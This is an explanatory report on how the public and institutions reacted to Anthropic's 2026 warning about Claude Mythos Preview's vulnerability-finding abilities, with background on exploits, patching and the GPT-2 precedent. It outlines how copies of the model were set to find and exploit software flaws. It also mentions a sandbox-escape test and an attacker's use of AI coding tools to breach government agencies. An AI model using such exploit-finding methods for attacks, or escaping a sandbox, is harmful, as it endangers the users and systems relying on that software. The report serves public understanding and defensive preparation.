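# Public perception of frontier AI threats, and why slow-moving risks receive less attention than visible crises

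## What a slow-moving risk is, and how software attacks work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The skill that lets these models write computer programs also lets them find mistakes in programs, including mistakes that a criminal or a hostile state could use to break in. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release for this reason. Banks and governments acted on the warning, but many commentators took it for marketing. How the public receives such warnings is partly a question of computer security and partly one of psychology, news and politics.

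An attack that has not happened leaves nothing to photograph. After an earthquake or a war, journalists can show ruined buildings and report a date, a place and people's names. A flaw in the software that runs a water plant looks the same the day before someone exploits it as it did ten years earlier. The literary scholar Rob Nixon, who calls gradual harm "slow violence", described in a text on the Nelson Institute's website the problem of finding images and stories for disasters that are "anonymous and that star nobody". He wrote mainly about pollution and climate, but the problem also applies to software flaws.

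### Visible crises and slow-moving risks

A visible crisis is a sudden event with a date, a place and identifiable victims. A slow-moving risk builds up gradually or causes harm late, and there is no single moment when it becomes obvious. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) makes a similar distinction in *The Sendai Framework Terminology* (2017) between slow-onset disasters, which emerge gradually, and sudden-onset disasters, which follow a hazardous event that comes quickly or unexpectedly.

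Political scientists use the term "creeping crisis" for a kind of slow-moving threat. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Under this definition, smaller events foreshadow the threat, attention to it rises and falls, and authorities do too little about it. On this view, a danger can grow for years without anyone seeing it as a crisis.

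Visible crises and slow-moving risks are the two ends of a scale, and most real dangers lie somewhere along it. An earthquake is at the visible end because instruments record when it begins and nobody disputes afterwards that it happened. Its end is less clear, since rebuilding can take years. Crisis researchers call events that start fast and close slowly "long-shadow" crises.

A pandemic is harder to classify as sudden or slow. Boin and colleagues list an epidemic next to the earthquake as something people recognise at once, yet their leading example of a creeping crisis is COVID-19, which arrived in full view and still surprised politicians and hospital administrators. UNDRR classifies epidemic disease as slow-onset. Both views are partly right, because a pandemic consists of scattered reports from elsewhere for weeks before the hospital wards fill. Even then, it is hard to convey in pictures.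 In an interview with the literary magazine Wasafiri (2022), Nixon compared COVID deaths with the burning towers of 9/11 and observed that the spread of a pathogen is much harder to turn into a story of emergency.

Climate change moves more slowly. Seas rise and rainfall shifts gradually, but what people see are forest fires and floods. Each happens at a particular time and place, so it can seem like an isolated misfortune.

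A growing stock of unpatched software flaws fits the description of a slow-moving risk at least as well. The Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) lists cyber threats alongside the climate, pandemics and drug-resistant bacteria. The break-in itself is sudden, and UNDRR counts the failure of critical infrastructure among sudden-onset disasters. But the flaws that make a break-in possible accumulate without any measurable sign like the rising temperatures of a warming climate, and the person who first discovers one may have good reason to keep quiet.

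Institutions find it awkward to handle a danger that may or may not strike soon, because it fits neither their routine for managing risks nor their routine for managing crises. A 2019 article from the LSE describes these as two separate worlds of government. Risk managers work without urgency because the harm has not materialised, while crisis managers work with great urgency and little certainty.

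### How a software attack works

A software attack depends on a chain of steps, usually in the order below, though an attacker may have a working method before the software's maker has a fix.

A software attack begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone misuse it. Many vulnerabilities are programming mistakes. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, also lists design decisions, bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems as causes. The possible harm ranges from someone seeing another person's private data to physical injury. Flaws can remain in widely used code for decades, and engineers call the build-up of old shortcuts and postponed repairs "technical debt".

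For most of the history of computing, finding a software flaw was slow, expensive work for experts. A well-meaning finder tells the maker privately and, by custom, allows about 90 days for a repair before publishing the flaw. The published flaw normally receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the US standards agency NIST, the catalogue dates from 1999, and the MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship. Someone who intends harm instead keeps the flaw or sells it. Security specialists call a flaw that attackers can use while no fix exists a "zero-day".

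To use the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of breaking into or misusing a system through a vulnerability. The US think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, compares an exploit to a crowbar. A sophisticated one can take a person days or weeks to build.

Once the maker knows of the flaw, it issues a patch, a software update that fixes it. But anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one, and the differences help show where the flaw is. The danger to people who have not yet updated can therefore rise as soon as the patch is released.

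Finally, users have to install the patch, and some do not. A phone can do this overnight, but a hospital or a water utility may have to take equipment out of service first. In a 2024 survey of industrial operators cited by IAPS, only 15% of organisations applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half of the respondents blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared downtime. Ordinary organisations are also slow. According to CPO Magazine's report on the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, organisations had patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers already use, and the median time to patch had risen from 32 days to 43. Some organisations do not know what software they run. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) recalls that when a severe flaw was revealed in 2021 in Log4j, a small component inside a vast number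 of other programs, many defenders first had to find out whether they used it.

The usable flaws at any moment are those that no well-meaning person has found and those whose patches users have not installed. The CVE catalogue measures neither group directly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026); another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to searching with AI. Because flaws exist before anyone lists them, a jump in the count may mean that the first group is shrinking. Dontje, who writes for the security group Cisco Talos, thinks the numbers may level off and decline once the backlog in old code is repaired; until then, each new entry means another patch to install.

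### Where AI speeds up attackers and defenders

AI speeds up several steps in this chain for both attackers and defenders. It helps defenders most in finding flaws. A software maker can use a model to check old code before an attacker does, and new code before it ships. Rehearsing an attack on one's own network requires scarce, expensive specialists, and models can make it affordable for organisations that have never done it.

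Attackers can use the same search, but much of their gain comes later, after a flaw is public. Google's threat analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn patches and announcements quickly into exploits than to discover new zero-days. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, describes one of their cases. Early in 2026, an AI research agent working without human direction found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the flaw's publication, the analysts saw one group of attackers using it, and within seven days five more groups had joined. The discovery helped defenders, but it also led to attacks on some BeyondTrust customers before they had patched the flaw.

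Estimates of how fast that race has become vary widely. IAPS gives an average of 2.3 years from disclosure to working exploit in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The security company Rapid7 instead measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that Rapid7's median fell from 8.5 days to five. Both figures leave out the great majority of flaws, for which no exploit ever appears, so they don't measure how likely an attack is.

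AI has helped least with installing patches, which has become slower on Verizon's figures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) foresaw the result in May 2025. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it almost certain that there would be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large number that do not, and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported a year later that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws. Computer Weekly reported that Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" of technical debt in both free and commercial software.

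Frontier AI does not explain the whole problem. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw, more than begin with stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon partly blames AI, but the data come from 2025, before the models that caused the alarm. CPO Magazine reads the same numbers as a sign that organisations are struggling to keep up with patching.

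### Capability, threat and incident

In everyday speech, people use "threat" for almost anything alarming about AI. Much of the later dispute over Mythos comes from confusing three narrower ideas. A capability is what a model can do in a test. A threat is a capability available to someone who would use it. An incident is harm that occurred.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, showed that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a company network. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. It failed on a separate simulation of industrial equipment, and neither test caused any data loss.

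A threat also requires a person. NIST's *threat source* entry includes the intent to exploit a vulnerability as well as the method, and the engineering body IEEE says that a vulnerability does no harm until a capable attacker has a path to it. A powerful model that only a few chosen companies can use may therefore pose less of a threat than a weaker one that anybody can rent.

In an incident in 2025 and 2026, one attacker used the commercial tools Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies and take hundreds of millions of citizens' records. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the attacker directed every stage of the intrusion. The breach came before the Mythos announcement, so serious harm did not require the most capable model.

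Most capabilities and most flaws never lead to an incident. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, according to a VulnCheck figure cited by Cornelißen. For flaws discovered by AI, the share was about 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft published 975 vulnerability advisories in September 2026, and attackers had exploited the flaws described in three of them. As Dontje puts it, "Disclosure does not equal weaponization." But these percentages count flaws and don't measure damage, so the Log4j flaw that sent defenders scrambling in 2021 counts as only one vulnerability.

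Readers can confuse what a model can do with what attackers are doing. An alarmed reader hears that a model can break into every major web browser and concludes that a wave of break-ins is under way, while a sceptical one sees no wave and concludes that the model could never do it. Specialists can also seem to disagree more than they do. IAPS calls Mythos and the trend behind it a national security risk that needs urgent action, reasoning mainly from what models can do and how fast they are improving. CSIS calls fears of autonomous AI attacks understandable but misplaced, reasoning from what attackers are doing now, which is mostly using old methods faster and more cheaply. Both want quicker patching. They disagree about how long attackers will lag behind what models can do in tests, and neither test scores nor incident counts can settle that alone.

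Some official bodies try to keep the categories separate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI news that classifies each case as an "incident" or a "hazard". Its entry on the NCSC's warning is titled *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026).

### Concern, salience and action

This report also distinguishes three kinds of response to a danger. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about it. Salience is how readily it comes to mind unprompted and competes with other issues for attention. Action is what people do about it.

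Most parents would say they would be very upset to lose all the photos of their children on their phone. This concern may be entirely sincere, but its salience is low, because dinner and the school run are more pressing and the parents can go a year without thinking about the risk. Then a friend drops a phone in a lake, and they talk about it at every meal for a week. Some of them back up their photos that week, while others intend to but have forgotten by the following month. A neighbour who has never thought about the risk has a complete copy because the phone's maker turned on automatic backup by default.

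The neighbour's case matters for software, where much of the protection comes from automatic updates and from technicians the public never meets. The level of public worry doesn't prove whether anyone is acting. Boin and colleagues note that citizens may worry about an emerging danger while politicians dismiss it, and that a symbolic gesture can calm some people and alarm others. Asking people in a survey how worried they are measures concern, while asking them to name the country's most important problem comes closer to measuring salience. Neither question measures whether people have acted, for example by installing a patch.

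## How the warning about Claude Mythos was received in April 2026

### The announcement and Project Glasswing

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to the launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe, but it did not report an attack.

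Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for access, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws the project had fixed.

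Anthropic wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with Mythos, states in a footnote that the company's formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

### The evidence Anthropic published

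*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a blog post by the company's own security researchers, contained most of the technical detail. The researchers wrote that they put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. They gave each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same flaw, starting with the files most likely to contain one. Another copy then read each report and threw out the trivial ones.

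The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. About a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, produced this and several dozen other findings. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The researchers thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

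Mythos differed most from earlier models in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

The public evidence for "thousands" of serious flaws was much thinner. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. Hired experts had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic extrapolated from that sample to the rest. Carlini and colleagues conceded that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To partly address this, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed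 from the hidden documents. Anthropic set itself a limit of 135 days after reporting a flaw to the software's maker to release the document. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that the company already had the same text in April, but readers still have to judge whether the flaw is serious.

Critics also complained about the system card, which has only six or seven pages on the cyber assessment out of about 245, and nearly 40 on the model's possible welfare. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, reported that the cyber pages contained no list of CVEs, rate of false alarms or independent reproduction of the results. The page count alone is a weak argument, because the card covers every aspect of the model and refers readers to Anthropic's blog post for the findings in real software. A stronger objection is that Anthropic compared Mythos only with its own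 earlier models in the Firefox test, so readers could not tell how far ahead of other companies it was. To its credit, Anthropic also disclosed that in an outside test Mythos had found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a barrier that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine.

### How governments and banks responded

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were preparing for it. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting.

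News of the private meeting came out two days later, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed it on Fox News. A source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) said Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, so the government's alarm was not wholly independent of the company's. Hassett spoke of Anthropic "agreeing to hold back" the model until officials had worked things out, whereas Anthropic had presented the decision as its own.

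The same administration was fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute. A government in a legal dispute with a company has little obvious reason to promote its product.

Other countries followed within days. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on Friday 10 April. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, were holding urgent talks with the NCSC, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the model was also on the agenda of a standing group in which the Bank and financial firms discuss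 how to withstand disruption. On 15 April two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were now becoming able to do that work.

A week later the standing group met and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Outsiders can do little to check that verdict, and the firms were partly judging themselves. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the conduct authority jointly warned that current frontier models already had greater cyber capabilities than a skilled human practitioner and worked faster and more cheaply, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

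Germany's federal cyber security agency, the BSI, was just as concerned, although it had not tested the model. Its president, Claudia Plattner, had spoken with the developers and expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities, according to the news agency report *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). By 16 April the German Banking Association was consulting its members' cyber experts, the finance ministry and other authorities. Kolja Gabriel of the association said it expected a series of software updates shortly (Sims, 2026, *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities*). The financial regulator BaFin told firms to be ready to deal quickly with newly discovered flaws.

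German bankers were calmer in public. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank and was speaking for the association, saw no cause for "panic or alarm bells", according to Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026). The association had nonetheless set up a working group, mainly to help smaller banks. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, objected to leaving the model with a select group of big US corporations. He wanted all relevant institutions to have access so that none gained an unfair advantage, Bloomberg reported in *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

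Most of this official activity consisted of meetings, letters and working groups. Banks depend on software makers for most of their patches, which limited what they could do in the first weeks beyond preparing to install them. It is hard to judge from outside how much repair work followed, because banks do not publicise the state of their defences.

### Alarm and doubt among commentators

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman brought the warning to general readers. He called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and feared that any criminal, terrorist organisation or small country could hack major infrastructure if such a tool became widely available. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the column at length in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* as an example of what went wrong in the coverage.

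Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth" in a video a few days after the launch. He later took the line back, explaining in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that breaking into a system requires stringing together enough serious flaws, not just finding them, and that only the best state-backed hackers had ever broken into iPhones remotely. He put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, but still considered AI's effect on computer security a huge deal that called for a major response.

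Some independent writers sided with Anthropic after checking for themselves. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traced the OpenBSD repair to a patch of 25 March and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Willison also quoted two programmers who maintain widely used software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, had received worthless AI-written bug reports for months, until they suddenly became good about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Their testimony is useful because neither was promoting Mythos, though both were describing AI tools in general.

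The lawyer Cathy Gellis also took the danger seriously, but doubted that Glasswing would reach everyone who needed it. In Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), she pointed out that large companies might cope, while dentists' offices, hospitals and towns had older software and less money to secure it.

### Objections about motive, size and novelty

Sceptics made three kinds of objection. Some called the announcement marketing, some thought Anthropic had exaggerated the size of the leap, and some argued that attackers could already do what Mythos did. Many people combined these objections, but each needs different evidence. A working browser exploit, for example, is evidence of what Mythos can do but not of why Anthropic publicised it.

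Both people who believed in the danger and people who did not questioned Anthropic's motive for the warning. David Sacks, who heads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said that the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously", but added that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos of the security start-up Corridor saw a real threat from AI-assisted hackers but mocked the company's "marketing schtick", comparing its cute cartoons to announcing the atomic bomb in a comic strip. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*, which carried both remarks, noted that awe of its technology was good for Anthropic's business and might help with a rumoured public share sale. flyingpenguin went further and described the $100 million in credits as a subsidy to customers for endorsing the product. A profit motive would not make the warning false,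 and Sacks and Stamos both spoke as if it might be true.

The day after the launch, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He also objected that Anthropic had run its browser test with the sandbox turned off. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. In an earlier post, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he had recommended a thread by the AI and cybersecurity expert Heidy Khlaaf explaining why things were probably not as bad as Anthropic said. Newport pointed to a standard test on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which looked to him like no more than solid progress.

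The Firefox result best supports this objection. flyingpenguin noticed that nearly all the successes came from the same two bugs, which Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already patched. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The figure of 181 exploits therefore overstates how many different flaws Mythos could use. By Anthropic's account, Mythos still outperformed its predecessor, using four distinct bugs to Opus 4.6's one and doing best even without the two easy bugs.

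Wiblin answered the argument from test scores by saying that no standard test measures the ability that had frightened people, which was finding serious new flaws in important software. Also, even when progress looks steady on a graph, what is practical can change suddenly. Outside assessments fell between the claims in the launch statement and those of its harshest critics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called Mythos "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly, and the research group Epoch AI found a major advance in writing exploits.

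Newport questioned whether Mythos's abilities were new, citing a 2024 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given. Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, in almost the same words it later used for Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that the abilities were new: "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." The most widely cited evidence came from the security start-up AISLE, which tested small, cheap models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected one of these flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD.

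AISLE's models had an easier task than Mythos. A reader commenting on Newport's article pointed out that AISLE gave them the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos started from whole programs. The same reader noted that Newport had counted the experiment twice, once from AISLE and once from a technology executive repeating its result. Even a sounder experiment would give little reason for comfort. If cheap models that anyone can download can find such flaws, then keeping Mythos from the public protects less than Anthropic suggested, and software is in more danger. Wiblin also argued that society's response should depend on what AI can do in absolute terms, far more than on how much of that ability is unique to one model.

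Most of the critics saw some cause for concern. Newport accepted that language models had created "significant cybersecurity concerns" in recent years. Marcus credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and concluded that governments should oversee which models companies may release, because rival firms might be less careful. The critics disagreed with the officials about what to do before anyone could check the claims. Newport wanted to disregard almost everything AI companies say until outsiders have verified it. The BSI took Anthropic's statements very seriously without having tested the model. Newport's rule protects the public from misleading sales campaigns, but a bank that followed it would lose time to prepare if the warning turned out to be right.

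### A warning in the middle of a war

The visible crisis of those weeks was the war with Iran, which had driven up oil and gas prices. Mythos had caused no known damage, yet it competed with the war for the attention of powerful people. Friedman opened his column by saying that he would normally be writing about the war but was interrupting himself for Mythos. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech in New York on 14 April that it would be reasonable to think of events in the Gulf as the latest challenge, until the news came that Anthropic might be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026).

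The newspaper City AM, in *Bank of England*, took Bailey to mean that Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the war did. The quoted sentence only gives the order in which the two arrived and does not compare their size. Bailey also told the audience that much about the threat to banks was still unknown.

Within two weeks, the warning had drawn the attention of a US Treasury secretary, the heads of several central banks, British ministers, the chiefs of some of the world's largest banks and a leading newspaper columnist, so it was not ignored. Elites paid it a great deal of attention for a danger without a single identifiable victim, but this does not show how many ordinary people had heard of Mythos or gave it any further thought.

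The warning may have received attention partly because it soon acquired some features of a visible crisis. The meeting at the Treasury had a date, a place and a list of famous names. Anthropic made its announcement on Tuesday 7 April, and the story of the bankers' meeting broke on Thursday 9 April. Bailey thought he had woken up to the news "last Friday", 10 April.

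## Why warnings from AI companies are taken for marketing

A person can doubt Anthropic's warning without knowing anything about browser exploits. Companies seldom turn down money, so when one says its product is too powerful to sell, people naturally look for a commercial reason. This suspicion is reasonable, and simple arithmetic shows how much doubt it justifies.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

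According to Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, how much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. The reader also thinks the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were large and 80% of the time if it were small, because a warning brings publicity either way. Now imagine 100 such models. Twenty are dangerous, and the company warns about 18 of them. Eighty are not, and it warns about 64 of those. Of the 82 warnings, 18 are correct, which is 22%. As a formula:

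P(danger given warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The warning shifts the reader's estimate by two percentage points. Someone who trusts the company more, and thinks it would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, should go from 20% to 69% after the same warning. These two people may agree entirely about computer security and differ only in how much they trust the company.

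An independent evaluator, such as a government testing body, can bring them closer together. Suppose it reports a serious danger in 80% of cases where one exists and in 10% of cases where none does. The table shows how the evaluator's finding changes the sceptic's estimate, which was 22% after the company's warning.

| What the sceptic hears next | Chance of hearing it if the danger is large | Chance of hearing it if the danger is small | Belief afterwards |
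|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports a serious danger | 80% | 10% | 69% |
| The evaluator reports little danger | 20% | 90% | 6% |
| An evaluator that leans towards the company reports a serious danger | 80% | 40% | 36% |

The evaluator's report is useful evidence because the evaluator could have reached the opposite conclusion. The report may be much weaker evidence if the evaluator depends on the company for access or publishes only what the company allows. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of the company's. If the evaluator only repeats the company's test, both can be wrong for the same reason, and the evaluator's report adds almost nothing.

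The UK AI Security Institute ran its own test of Mythos, a simulated attack on a company network, so the result should have made a sceptic more confident that the model could carry out a long attack. It was little evidence for or against Anthropic's count of thousands of serious flaws.

A warning that carries no information leaves belief where it was, at about 20% in this example, but sceptics sometimes go too far and treat the probability as zero. Even 20% may be enough to act on. If a bank can spend £1 million on preparations that would prevent a £20 million loss, the spending pays for itself at any probability above 5%. The bank's managers can therefore have good reason to prepare their staff for a lot of patches even if they think the warning is advertising.

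### Was withholding Mythos a costly signal?

People who stand to gain from being believed can sometimes prove their sincerity with a costly signal, an act that would be too difficult or expensive for someone who did not mean it. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, made the classic version of this argument. A degree can show an employer that a job applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that a less able person would have found the degree too hard to get. Expense alone does not prove sincerity, since an insincere company can also pay for a big advertising campaign.

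The same reasoning applies to a company that holds back a model. If the model is harmless, the company gains by holding it back only when the publicity is worth more than the lost profit. If the model is dangerous, the company also avoids the lawsuits and damage to its reputation that it could expect from selling it, so it can gain even when the publicity is worth less than the lost profit. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart only if the lost profit is large enough to deter a company with a harmless model but not one with a dangerous model. If the publicity is worth more than the lost profit, both companies will hold their models back, and outsiders can't tell from that decision whether a model is dangerous.

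C was probably large. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion in early April, so customers wanted its models. Extrapolating from past growth, Rob Wiblin guessed that general release of Mythos might have pushed the figure into the hundreds of billions. His figure is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that a release would have raised revenue. Rivals were also catching up, so by holding Mythos back Anthropic risked losing a lead it couldn't recover.

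The strongest reason to think C was small is that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Running Mythos for the public would have taken chips away from customers already paying for older models, so Anthropic lost only the difference between what Mythos and the older models would have earned on those chips. It had also only postponed much of the income, since the Glasswing participants would pay once their credits ran out and wider sales were to follow.

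Sceptics also think B was large. Anthropic presented Glasswing on a polished website that looked like a product launch, when it could have signed up its partners quietly and left the British institute to publish the test results. A coming share offering would make such publicity more valuable. In October Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering a trillion-dollar stock market listing. Investors who pay that much are buying future power, and a Treasury secretary summoning the heads of the big banks is one of the best advertisements for it.

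The shortage of computing also weakens the sceptics' argument that the warnings were advertising, because a company that cannot serve its existing customers gains little by attracting more. People who think Anthropic lacked the chips to release Mythos therefore have to argue that the publicity was aimed at investors, governments or future employees.

Publicity also had an honest use, because thousands of organisations outside Glasswing needed warning to prepare for a rush of patches. A leak might have started the same rumours and given people less information.

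Anthropic holds most of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. Dated records of the decision would show whether staff argued about misuse or about chips, and records of computing use would show whether the company could have served Mythos widely in April. Outsiders can compare the date of a wider release with the dates when the safeguards passed their tests and when new data centres opened, although these could easily fall close together. They can also see what Anthropic does when a rival already sells an equally capable model, because holding back then loses more business and attracts less press coverage. A rule written in advance would also have helped, but Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, so nobody could check the decision against a standard set before the company knew what the model would be worth.

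Without such records, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is modest evidence that it believed its own warning. Even a perfect costly signal would show only that the company was sincere, and sincere people can misjudge how dangerous something is.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The suspicion also has a history. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in believable English, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure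 the decision was right.

The phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release", does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal for the company to publish the model, linked the phrase to a flurry of media coverage. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had given a few journalists the full model before publishing the research, and that one of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Researchers could not study the model and had only a list of bullet points about the danger. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern discussed accusations that the company was seeking hype, and admitted being "pretty shocked" by how well the model wrote.

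EFF also objected to OpenAI's comparison of its decision to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until it is patched. No manufacturer could fix the public's tendency to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest. This objection is much weaker against Glasswing, because Mythos had found flaws in particular programs whose maintainers could repair them.

In May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of increasingly large versions of the model. The first had been 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter of the full size. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gave the minimal evidence of misuse as one reason for releasing the larger versions.

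OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nine months, by which time it had some results from outside partners. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Other developers had already released larger models. Five years on, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

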